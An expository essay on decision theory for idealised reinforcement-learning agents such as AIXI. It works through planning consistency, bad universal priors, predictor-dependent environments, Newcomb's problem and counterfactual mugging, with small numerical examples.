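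Leike and Hutter regard the choice between tied actions as arbitrary. The choice usually doesn't matter, but they construct a universal prior under which every policy ties. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the agent lives for m cycles. They build a universal computer whose programs all begin with a string of m bits. If the k-th bit is 1, the computer swaps the agent's action in cycle k for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All 2^m strings have equal weight, so for every program that rewards action 0 in the first cycle, there is an equally likely one that rewards action 1. The agent therefore expects the same percepts whatever it does.

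Under this "indifference prior", planning and replanning still agree up to ties, but this agreement no longer rules anything out. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the computer is unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases while the computer stays the same.

### Programs that stop producing output

Some programs in the universal prior print a few percepts and then halt, or run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one. This shortfall can depend on what the agent does, unlike a shortfall in the starting weights, which is only a constant factor.

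*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares two ways of valuing a policy when the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than one because some programs stop producing percepts. The iterative value, which Hutter's formula for AIXI uses, multiplies the total reward of each complete history by that history's probability, so a reward counts only if the program keeps producing percepts until the end of the agent's life. The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of the history up to that reward, so the reward still counts if the program stops later. The two values are equal if the probabilities always sum to one.

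In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε, and the environment then continues forever with no further reward. The recursive values are 1 and ε (leaving out a common discount factor). The iterative values are 0 and ε, because no history continues after the first action. An agent that maximises iterative value therefore chooses the second action and does not maximise its expected reward.

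The agent makes only one choice in this example, so it has no chance to depart from a plan. To give it that chance, suppose it receives a reward of 10 in cycle 1 and makes its last choice in cycle 2. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 3 in one program and produces no percept in another, and the agent gives the two programs equal weight.

| Valuation | Plan safe, valued at the start | Plan risky, valued at the start | Safe, valued in cycle 2 | Risky, valued in cycle 2 |
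| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iterative | 11 | 6.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Recursive | 11 | 11.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Normalised | 11 | 13 | 1 | 3 |

With iterative values, the agent plans to play safe, because half of the 10 would drop out of the calculation if it took the risk. By cycle 2, the 10 is no longer in the sum, and the agent prefers the risk. The proof includes rewards collected on the way to h in the constant C, but under the iterative valuation their contribution depends on what the agent does after h, so C is no longer constant. The recursive valuation keeps C constant, so planning and replanning agree again.

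The last row shows another repair, Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the probabilities at every step so that they add up to one. The agent then ignores the program that stops producing output and expects 3 from the risky action. Its plan and later choice agree here too, but it is more willing to take risks than the agent that uses recursive values, so the two could choose different actions in another environment.

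Another option is to remove every program that eventually stops. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes this for sequence prediction, where a single constant is then enough to correct the remaining weights. However, the resulting probabilities are even harder to compute than Solomonoff's original ones. Once the agent conditions on what it has seen, the original probabilities are limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer, though we never know how close the guesses are. Leike and Hutter report that these conditional probabilities are no longer limit computable when the stopping programs are removed.

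Leike and Hutter show that, for agents with an infinite horizon, the recursive value allows a limit-computable version of AIXI that comes as close to optimal as one likes. With the iterative value, this is impossible for at least some universal computers. AIXI's infinite-horizon definition used the iterative value because that value was a natural adaptation of search methods for two-player games.

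### Worst-case reasoning over a set of priors

Wyeth and Hutter consider two readings of the missing probability. On one, it is the chance that the agent dies. On the other, the program has stopped making forecasts and the agent doesn't know what comes next. An ignorant agent can consider every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations. This gives it a set of probability distributions, so it needs a rule for choosing a policy with them. They examine a pessimistic rule, which values each policy by the distribution in the set under which it does worst.

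If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation gives no further reward, and this rule gives the recursive value. Otherwise the two readings can lead to different actions. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before giving the reward. Rewards in successive cycles have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1, and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the end means no further reward. But the lowest reward in this environment is 1, so an agent that treats the end as ignorance about what follows assumes at least 1 for each missing cycle. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better choice.

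Worst-case rules can also make an agent depart from its plan. The standard illustration is an urn like the one the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One third of the balls are red. The rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions, so the share of black balls, b, could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is right.

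| | Bet on red if not yellow | Bet on black if not yellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning, before the draw | 1/3 + (2/3 − b) = 1 − b | b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3 |
| Worst case before the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of winning, after "not yellow" | (1/3) / (1/3 + b) | b / (1/3 + b) |
| Worst case after "not yellow" | 1/3 | 0 |

Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, because black and yellow balls together make up two thirds of the urn and a yellow ball wins whichever bet the agent plans. After hearing "not yellow", the agent updates each distribution in its set. It then switches to red, because a bet on black is certain to lose if the urn has no black balls, whereas a bet on red wins at least a third of the time. Before the draw, an agent that will switch has a guaranteed chance of only 1/3.

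The environment is action-driven, and an agent with a single prior would have no reason to switch. If the expected value of b is below 1/3, such an agent prefers red both before and after the announcement, and if it is above 1/3, black both times. For a worst-case agent, the problem again comes from C, the 2/3 − b chance of winning with a yellow ball. C is the same for both policies at any given b, but it doesn't cancel because the worst b may differ between the policies. The agent could keep to its plan by continuing to count what it would have won on yellow, which is roughly how infra-Bayesian updating avoids the problem.

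Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case agent stays consistent without any such correction. They note that a policy with the highest worst-case value at the start remains optimal later, except at histories with probability zero. In their sets of distributions, probability that goes missing after a history can only go to continuations of that history, so the agent can work out the worst case after one percept without considering what would have happened after another. In the urn, a single unknown number links the worst cases after different percepts. Wyeth and Hutter also show that, with non-negative utilities, their worst-case value equals an ordinary expectation in which a history that breaks off has the value of its worst continuation, so the argument for a single prior applies. They don't claim that the agent ought to be pessimistic, and suggest looking for a principled way to normalise the probabilities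 instead.

The agent must also remember its whole history. Leike notes that in general no shorter summary contains everything relevant about the past. An agent that forgets, like the absent-minded driver in a well-known puzzle, may also be unable to follow a plan that depends on what it has forgotten.

### What agreement does not guarantee

An agent that satisfies all these assumptions can still behave terribly. Planning and replanning start from the same prior, so if the prior is bad, both produce the same bad policy.

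Leike and Hutter demonstrate this in *Bad Universal Priors* with a prior they call dogmatic. Take any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Let "hell" be an environment that produces the same percepts as ξ while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. Hell is action-driven because it responds only to actions the agent has actually taken. The dogmatic prior gives hell weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2, where ε is small. This prior is still universal because every computable environment has some weight.

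With ε = 0.1, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent considers hell ten times as likely as ξ. As long as it follows π, both make the same predictions, so its observations never change that ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are normalised to the same range, the most it can expect from departing from π is 1/11, or about 0.09. If ξ predicts an average reward of 0.12 from doing nothing, the agent will do nothing, even in a world where getting up would give a reward of 1 in every cycle. An updateless agent with this prior would choose the same policy at the start, and an updating agent never observes anything that would make it switch.

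For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter show that any policy π is the only optimal policy under some universal prior, at the histories π can reach. The prior depends on the choice of universal computer, so that choice can determine everything the agent does. Under such a dogmatic prior, the agent deviates from π only if its expected future reward under π becomes very low, since it then has little to lose.

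AIXI can miss better actions even with a less extreme prior. Leike explains that a learning agent learns to predict the value of the policy it follows, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI eventually stops exploring. It follows that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can match the best policy's long-run average performance in every computable environment.

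Lattimore and Hutter construct an uncomputable agent that does achieve this in all deterministic computable environments under geometric discounting. It resembles AIXI but keeps exploring, less and less often. AIXI would reject this extra exploration both at the start and when the time came to explore, because its policy would already include any experiment that raised expected reward under its prior.

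## What changes when the environment responds to the policy itself?

With a predictor, planning and replanning can produce different policies even for an agent with a fixed lifetime and a single prior. In a policy-dependent environment, what the agent would do after one history can affect its rewards after another. When the agent replans after the first history, it may have ruled out the second, and it then ignores the rewards there.

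### Environments that take the policy as an input

In an action-driven environment, the probability of the next percept is μ(e | h, a). A policy-dependent environment has one more input:

μ(e | h, a, π).

Here π is the whole policy. The probability of a complete history h is still the product of its percept probabilities, but it now depends on more of the policy than just the actions it takes in h, so we write it as μ(h | π).

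*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) extends Hutter's framework by making the environment a function of the agent as well as the history. This "extended environment" can run the agent on situations that have not happened. Rewinding an ordinary environment and sending the agent down a different path would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first path.

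They prove that two agents can act identically on every history they can reach and still earn different rewards. In their example, the environment begins by running the agent on a fictional history in which it has already taken action b. If the agent would now take action a, it gets an initial reward of 1, and otherwise it gets 0. All later rewards are 0. One agent always takes a. A second agent does the same except after the fictional history, where it takes b. Neither agent takes b in reality, so neither reaches that history, yet the first earns 1 and the second earns 0 because they would respond to it differently.

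Reputation can have a similar effect without any simulation. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a driverless car. Suppose engineers test two driving styles by switching between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, and the careful style performs better. Once many such cars are on the road and people know they rarely take risks, drivers start to cut them off. Trips take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

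Bell and colleagues also formalise Newcomb's problem with small numbers. If a policy takes one box with probability x, the opaque box contains 10 with probability x, and taking both boxes always adds 5. One-boxing then has an expected reward of 10x, and two-boxing 10x + 5. The value of the policy is

x · 10x + (1 − x) · (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

which is highest when x = 1. At that point the policy is worth 10, but taking both boxes would be worth 15 if the policy stayed the same. Bellman's equation requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of its best action, so it fails here.

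This matters for learning algorithms that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an algorithm settles on a policy, every action the policy takes must be the best one given that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only the policy of always taking both boxes meets that condition, and it is worth 5.

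### The extra term in the proof

The earlier proof compared two policies, π and π′, that differ only at a history h or after it. It worked because C, the part of a policy's value that does not come from h onwards, cancelled. With a predictor in the environment, changing the policy at h can change C, and it can also change the probability of reaching h. The difference in value becomes

V(π′) − V(π) = W(h) · [G(π′, h) − G(π, h)] + X.

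W(h) is the prior probability of reaching h under π. The bracket is the gain that an agent would calculate at h using its posterior. The extra term X is

X = C(π′) − C(π) + Σ(μ) w(μ) · [μ(h | π′) − μ(h | π)] · G(μ, π′, h).

In an action-driven environment, X is zero. In a policy-dependent one, updateless evaluation includes X, while updating evaluation omits it. Apart from ties, the two rank the policies differently exactly when X has the opposite sign to the bracket and is larger in magnitude than W(h) times the bracket. A predictor that ignores what the agent would do at h therefore cannot make the rankings differ. If h is rare, W(h) is small, so even a weak response elsewhere can outweigh a large gain at h.

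Alexander and colleagues' game Tempting Button illustrates the extra term, X. Each turn, a button is present with probability 0.25. Pushing it gives a reward of 1, and leaving it alone gives −1. When there is no button, the environment computes what the agent would have done if there had been one, and gives −1 if the agent would have pushed it and 1 if not. Switching from never pushing to always pushing adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the average reward per turn through the turns with a button. X, the change from the turns without one, is 0.75 × (−2) = −1.5. The switch lowers the average reward from 0.5 to −0.5, even though pushing is the better action whenever the agent sees a button.

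Alexander and colleagues ran four standard reinforcement learning algorithms in this game for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. Q-learning, DQN and A2C averaged between −0.45 and −0.50 per turn, about what an agent would earn by always pushing. PPO did better but still averaged −0.24. The algorithms were not given the rule in advance, and they had little chance of learning it because their reward in a turn without a button did not depend on their action in that turn.

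In Tempting Button, X comes from rewards on other histories, but it can also come from the chance of reaching h. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a blackmailer who forecasts whether an agent would pay and threatens only those he expects to pay. Suppose paying costs 10, the threatened harm would cost 30, and the forecast is right 90% of the time. Agents that pay are threatened 90% of the time and lose 9 on average. Agents that refuse are threatened 10% of the time and lose 3 on average. Once an agent has been threatened, however, it loses 20 less by paying than by refusing.

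In the formula, switching from paying to refusing contributes 0.9 × (−20) = −18 at h, while X is (0.1 − 0.9) × (−30) = 24, so the total gain is 6. An agent that uses updating evaluation pays, and it keeps receiving threats because it is willing to pay.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's own probabilities

X is zero by definition for AIXI, because the environment does not take the policy as an input. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, uses the same restriction to explain why an impossibility theorem about good decisions does not apply to AIXI.

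Hoang divides an agent into a decision system, which chooses, and an epistemic system, which assigns probabilities, including to the agent's own choices. A choice is counterfactually bad if, under these probabilities, the expected reward is higher conditional on a different choice. This comparison requires every option to have a positive probability, since one can't condition on an event with probability zero. Hoang proves that there is a decision problem with n options in which any such agent assigns probability at least 1 − 1/n to making a counterfactually bad choice.

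The proof uses n closed boxes and a predictor that knows the probability the epistemic system assigns to the agent choosing each box. At least one box must have a probability of 1/n or less. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first such box and leaves the others empty. The epistemic system can deduce which box is full, yet it assigns a total probability of at least 1 − 1/n to the other choices, all of which it knows are bad. With ten boxes, the agent is at least 90% confident that it will choose badly. Raising the full box's probability above 1/n doesn't help, because the predictor then puts the reward in a different box.

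In AIXI's framework, the expected reward for an action does not depend on how likely the agent was to take it. Hoang describes AIXI's rewards as a linear function of its policy. For example, if at some history a policy takes action A with probability x and action B otherwise, its expected reward from there is

x · r(A) + (1 − x) · r(B),

where r(A) and r(B) are fixed numbers. The graph of this expression is a straight line, so its highest point is at x = 0 or x = 1 (or everywhere, if the actions tie). This is why an action-driven environment always has a deterministic optimal policy.

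If a predictor responds to x, then r(A) and r(B) can vary with x. Bell and colleagues use an old puzzle in which Death forecasts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and goes to the same city. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability x and Death goes there with the same probability, the policy is worth

x · 10(1 − x) + (1 − x) · 10x = 20x(1 − x).

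Choosing either city with certainty is worth 0 to the traveller, while tossing a fair coin to choose is worth 5, so no deterministic policy is optimal.

A predictor can make the best policy disagree with the best action even when a policy's value is linear in its action probabilities. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability x has value 5 + 5x, so the best policy always one-boxes. But at any fixed x, two-boxing has a higher expected payoff than one-boxing.

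Updateless evaluation does not overcome Hoang's theorem. If the epistemic system knows the policy's probabilities, no policy can choose the full box with probability greater than 1/n, and choosing among the boxes uniformly at random achieves this limit. The agent also observes nothing before it chooses, so updating does not cause the limit.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, updating is what holds the agent back. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in 2009, and *Towards a New Decision Theory* presents it as a short program. A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecast that the agent would have paid after heads. (In Nesov's post, the agent pays after tails.)

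For a control case, suppose Omega gives the agent $10,000 after tails whatever it would have done after heads.

| | Heads | Tails | Value at the start | Value after heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mugging, pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Mugging, refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Control, pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Control, refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

If the forecast is perfect, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950 at the start, and refusing has an expected value of zero. After heads, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. In the formula, W(h) is 1/2, the bracketed term is −100 and X is 5,000.

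In the control case, a policy of paying still has the same value, but refusing is now worth $5,000, so refusing is better under both evaluations. The evaluations differ only if the $10,000 prize depends on what the agent would do after heads.

Ordinary updating drops the value of the tails branch once the agent learns that the coin landed heads. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may be incomplete, has an update rule that retains such values. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as restricting a probability measure to the observed branch and moving the expected return from the other branches into a number called the offset. If we apply this to mugging separately for each policy, paying has a value of 0.5 × (−100) = −50 on the heads branch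 and an offset of 5,000, while refusing has 0 for both. The agent still prefers to pay after heads because the offset keeps the tails-branch value that ordinary updating drops.

### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

Dai's program does not specify how Omega makes its forecast. The agent has to examine the predictor and estimate how strongly the forecast depends on its own output. Let s be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if the agent would pay, and t the probability that it forecasts payment if the agent would refuse. At the start, paying is worth 5,000s − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000t. Paying is better if

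s − t > 0.01.

If Omega is right with probability q about both kinds of agent, then s = q and t = 1 − q, and the condition becomes q > 0.505. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is accurate enough, because the prize is 100 times the price.

The same threshold applies if the agent is sure the predictors are perfect but doesn't know which behaviour they reward. Suppose that after tails, predictors with total prior weight u give $10,000 to agents that would have paid, while predictors with weight v give it to agents that would have refused. Any remaining weight belongs to predictors whose gifts don't depend on the agent's behaviour, so we can leave those gifts out of the comparison. Paying is then worth 5,000u − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000v, so paying is better if u exceeds v by more than 0.01. If u = 0.30 and v = 0.28, paying is worth $50 more than refusing. If v rises to 0.295,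 refusing is worth $25 more.

For a coin that lands heads with probability p, a price c and a prize R, the agent should plan to pay if

(1 − p) · (s − t) · R > p · c.

With a perfect predictor and the original stakes, the inequality holds as long as p is below 100/101 (about 0.990). After heads, an agent that uses updating evaluation sets p to 1. This makes the left side zero, so the agent won't pay, however accurate the predictor or large the prize.

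### Two separate choices about how to evaluate an action

Unlike a causal agent that replans, an updateless agent counts effects that work through a prediction, and it uses the prior instead of the posterior. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging show that these two differences are separate. The table gives the gain from taking one box when the predictor is 99% accurate, and the gain from planning to pay, or from paying, when Omega predicts perfectly.

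| Effects through prediction | Weights | Newcomb's problem: gain from one-boxing | Mugging: gain from paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | Posterior | −$1,000 | −$100 |
| Ignored | Prior | −$1,000 | −$50 |
| Counted | Posterior | $979,000 | −$100 |
| Counted | Prior | $979,000 | $4,950 |

Updating plays no part in Newcomb's problem, so only the treatment of predictions makes a difference there. In counterfactual mugging, an agent pays only if, like an updateless agent, it uses the prior and takes into account how its policy affects the prediction. If it uses the posterior instead, the prediction affects rewards only in the tails branch, which has posterior probability zero. If it uses the prior but ignores its policy's effect on the prediction, it expects the same reward from tails whatever it would do after heads.

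According to the old LessWrong wiki's entry on *Counterfactual Mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory refuse to pay, while updateless decision theory pays. Evidential decision theory takes the prediction into account but refuses because it conditions on the coin having landed heads. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes policy selection, choosing among whole policies before updating, as the first of two ideas behind Dai's updateless decision theory.

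Whether a prediction affects the best choice can also depend on what the agent knows about itself. In Hoang's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor estimates a probability ω that the player will take one box, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with that probability. Suppose the predictor has exactly the same information as the player's epistemic system, and both arrive at ω = 0.9. The opaque box is then worth $900,000 on average whichever choice the player makes, and the other box adds $1,000, so even a player who uses ordinary conditional probabilities should take both. If the predictor instead knows the player's decision procedure and its inputs, ω is 1 for a one-boxer and 0 for a two-boxer, and taking one box is better. For a player who evaluates single acts using conditional probabilities, the prediction affects which choice is better only if the predictor knows something about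 the coming decision that the player does not.

The answer changes again when the player chooses a policy instead of an act. A player who takes one box with probability x, facing a predictor who knows x, expects 1,000,000x + 1,000(1 − x) dollars, which is highest at x = 1. So even before any observation, evaluating acts and evaluating policies can lead to different choices. In the table row that combines "counted" with "posterior", the forecast is assumed to track the act itself.

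### When free information hurts

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information cannot lower the expected utility of a Bayesian who observes it before choosing. In the coloured-light example, the agent could take the same action whichever colour it sees, so seeing the light can't lower its expected utility.

Suppose Omega has tossed the coin but, before revealing the result, asks the agent for a binding answer on whether it will pay $100 if the coin landed heads. An agent that takes predictions into account and uses the posterior says yes. It has learned nothing about the coin, so its posterior still equals its prior, and its expected gain from saying yes is $4,950. If the agent can look at the coin before answering, it will refuse to pay whenever it sees heads. Omega predicts this and gives it nothing after tails. The free look therefore lowers the agent's expected gain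 from $4,950 to zero, and the agent would pay up to $4,950 to avoid it.

Good's proof fails for the same reason as Hutter's exchange of a maximum and a sum. Hutter could choose the reply to each percept separately because the reward after that percept depended only on that reply. In counterfactual mugging, the reward after tails depends on the reply to heads. An agent that chooses all its replies together can get at most $4,950 on average, while one that chooses its reply to heads using only the rewards after heads gets nothing.

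Free information does not hurt an updateless agent in this way, because its policy can prescribe the same reply whatever it sees. This assumes that the predictor responds to the agent's replies and not to whether the agent looked. A predictor that rewards the agent simply for not looking could make any observation harmful.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the same structure without an Omega. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal probability, and may show it. Suppose Bob, who knows how she makes decisions, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses $0.25. But when she sees a low card, she can reduce her loss to zero by showing it. If she always does so, Bob knows a hidden card must be high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, and her average loss rises to $0.50.

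Alice would do better if she never looked at her card. Showing a low card saves her $0.25 half the time, which adds $0.125 to her expected payoff. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses an extra $0.75 the other half of the time, which subtracts $0.375. Bob needs no special powers to do this, only a good understanding of Alice. *Embedded Agency* describes the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

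### Should the agent pay after heads?

These calculations don't settle what a rational agent should do when Omega appears, says the coin landed heads and asks for $100. In Nesov's post, the offer is unique, so the agent can't pay to build a reputation, and the agent didn't know about the game before the toss, so it couldn't have committed to paying. LessWrong's page on the problem reports an argument from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers in their world. But if paying now makes Omega's later forecasts more favorable to the agent, it is an ordinary investment, and an agent that uses updating evaluation may pay too.

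The main argument for paying is that it is the best policy to choose before the toss, whether the agent or its designer is choosing. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines the coin landing the other way and Omega explaining that it would have given the agent $10,000 but predicted that the agent would refuse to pay. The agent would then wish it were the kind that pays. The commenter argues that wanting to be that kind of agent means actually paying when asked.

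Another commenter replied that the two outcomes are no longer equally likely, because Omega has already tossed the coin and the agent has lost. A more general reply, familiar from Newcomb's problem, is that a disposition can be profitable even if some of the acts it leads to are irrational. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of a theory closely related to Dai's, presents this as the standard view in decision theory. Its example is a man who would rather pay hush money than have an indiscretion become public. If he were irrational enough to refuse, and his blackmailer knew this, she would leave him alone. He would be better off being irrational, but it doesn't follow that refusing is rational.

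This reply has less force for someone building an agent. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* favors agents that apply the best mapping from observations to actions. Such agents would refuse to pay the blackmailer and would pay Omega. A designer can accept this advice without deciding which individual acts are rational.

Supporters of paying also argue that an updateless agent has no reason to modify itself. An agent that updates would want to bind its later self if it heard about the game before the toss. Nesov suggests a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega. After heads, it would choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so it would pay. The contract is worth having because the agent expects to depart from its best plan without it. An updateless agent gets the same $4,950 without a contract.

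But an agent that uses updating evaluation can also sign the contract if it hears about the game in time. This shows that it should bind itself early, but not that it should pay if it hasn't. The agent could instead adopt a general rule in advance that covers games it has never heard of. If it cares only about effects its rule can cause, though, the rule will cover only forecasts that predictors make after it adopts the rule, because it has no causal reason to honour earlier ones. The wish to self-modify therefore supports something weaker than judging every choice by the original prior.

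The main argument against paying is that the rewarded branch isn't real, and the agent knows it. Nesov stipulates this in strong terms. Even if quantum physics creates many branches of the world, the coin lands the same way in almost all of them, so the agent can't tell itself that a counterpart elsewhere is collecting the money. It would hand over $100, and nobody would receive anything because of it except Omega. (If Omega forecasts by running a copy of the agent, the agent may not know whether it is the original, which complicates this argument.)

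A defender can answer that any agent persuaded by this argument would also get nothing when the coin lands tails, because Omega would predict its refusal to pay. Dai's formalism also allows a different answer, because it starts with preferences about how programs run. In the mugging example, each of the two runs has a weight of one half. If those weights express how much the agent cares about each run, learning which run it is in gives it no reason to care less about the other. An opponent can accept the mathematics but reject these preferences, because for someone who cares only about the actual world, the probabilities express uncertainty about which world that is, and seeing heads removes that uncertainty.

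A symmetric version of the game is meant to avoid this dispute. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if Omega forecast that the agent would have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing, so paying has a benefit in the actual world. But an agent that expects to behave the same way after heads and tails can choose to pay for this benefit alone, because its payment is evidence about the forecast that determines its reward. It need not care about the branch that didn't happen, so the symmetric game supports paying in the original game less than it first appears to.

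Other opponents object to the prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* accepts paying but questions the source of the two probabilities of 0.5 in the calculation. Omega tells the agent that the coin was fair and how it landed at the same time, so the agent may never have known the rules without also knowing the outcome. If Omega used the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin, an agent with enough computing power would be certain of the result from the start and could refuse, while a weaker agent would start at 0.5 and pay. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on a choice about how much it knew at the moment from which it judges its policies.

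The prior also has to cover predictors that the agent never meets. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent gives No-mega's world a prior weight of 0.0006 and Omega's world 0.001. Paying gains 0.001 × 4,950 = $4.95 from Omega's world, and refusing gains 0.0006 × 10,000 = $6 from No-mega's, so the agent should refuse. It should refuse even when Omega is standing in front of it and it is certain that it isn't in No-mega's world. With these payoffs, paying is better only if No-mega's weight is less than 49.5% of Omega's.

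Some commenters answer that No-mega deserves little weight, or that an equally plausible predictor with the opposite rule would cancel it out. Either could be right, but the agent would need to justify it from its prior. All Bayesian agents depend on their priors to some extent, but if an agent uses updating evaluation, repeated observations can reduce the weight of a false hypothesis until it hardly matters. An updateless agent still learns, in that its policy can respond to what it sees, but No-mega keeps its prior weight whenever the agent compares policies.

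*Embedded Agency* concludes that updateless decision theory is an elegant solution but makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A universal prior over computable policy-dependent environments would include both Omega and No-mega, but it would not settle which deserves more weight, because their program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer.

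## Can AIXI represent a predictor, or learn that it faces one?

Every environment in AIXI's prior is action-driven, so none of them takes the agent's policy as an input. AIXI can still represent some predictors exactly. Whether it can do so for a given predictor depends mostly on when the agent sees the result of the forecast. If the agent sees it after making the predicted choice, a program can compute the result from the choice itself.

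### Before or after the choice

In each cycle of Hutter's model, the environment reads the agent's action before it writes a percept. The environment's program does not have to determine hidden facts in the order they happened.

The usual form of Newcomb's problem meets this requirement because the agent opens the opaque box only after choosing. A program can wait for the action and then pay $1,000,000 if the agent takes only the opaque box, or $1,000 if it takes both. The agent's percepts are the same as they would be if a predictor had filled the box before the choice.

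Suppose instead that both boxes are transparent, and the predictor supplies the million only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. The percept "full" or "empty" comes before the action it depends on, so a program would have to print the percept before reading the action. In an action-driven environment, two policies that act alike up to that percept have the same chance of seeing a full box. But with a perfect predictor, a policy that leaves the $1,000 gets $1,000,000 and a policy that always takes both boxes gets $1,000, so no environment in AIXI's class can produce both results. If AIXI saw a full box and expected its contents not to change, it would take both boxes, so a perfect predictor would never show it a full box.

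| Problem | What the forecast affects | Can an action-driven program express this? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb, opaque box | The percept after the choice | Yes |
| Newcomb, transparent boxes | The percept before the choice | No |
| Counterfactual mugging | Rewards in runs where the choice never arises | No |

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities instead of its act. Even after the agent has taken one box, its chance of finding the reward of 10 depends on x, the probability with which its policy takes one box. The environment is therefore policy-dependent, although the agent opens the box last. But if an agent never randomises, x is 1 whenever it takes one box and 0 whenever it takes both, so a program that gives a reward of 10 for one box and 5 for both matches everything the agent could see. This applies to AIXI, which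 never randomises because it settles ties by a fixed rule.

### One choice and four hypotheses

Suppose AIXI faces the opaque version once, and only four hypotheses about the box matter.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Payoff for one box | Payoff for both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always full | a | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Always empty | b | $0 | $1,000 |
| Full if the agent takes one box | c | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
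| Full if the agent takes both | d | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The weights add up to one. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 1,000,000 · (a + c), and taking both has 1,000,000 · (a + d) + 1,000. One-boxing is therefore better if

c − d > 0.001.

The weight on "always full" cancels when the two choices are compared, and the weight on "always empty" enters only through the total. With a = b = 0.40, c = 0.15 and d = 0.05, taking one box is worth $550,000 and taking both is worth $451,000. If c and d were both 0.10, taking both would be better by exactly $1,000.

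The same condition applies to an unreliable predictor. If the predictor is right with probability q, then c = q and d = 1 − q, so one-boxing is better when q exceeds 0.5005. Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. With those stakes, c − d has to exceed 0.1, so the threshold is q = 0.55. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, their agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. They had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not have to learn anything.

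AIXI would have to get its weights from the universal prior and its own history. If the choice came at the start of its life, the weights would depend on the programs' lengths, which depend on the universal computer. An AIXI with long experience of ordinary objects would have seen that the contents of closed boxes don't depend on what anyone does next. It would favour "always full" and "always empty", because a program for "full if the agent takes one box" would need extra code for the exception.

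To see how much extra code it could afford, suppose "always full" and "always empty" have equal weight, d is negligible, and the exception adds k bits. Then

c = 2^(−k) / (2 + 2^(−k)),

which is 0.0019 for k = 8 and 0.00098 for k = 9. AIXI one-boxes if the exception takes at most eight bits, which isn't much for describing a predictor. Earlier evidence could make the exception much cheaper, for instance if AIXI had watched the predictor play against other people. So there is no general answer to whether AIXI one-boxes the first time.

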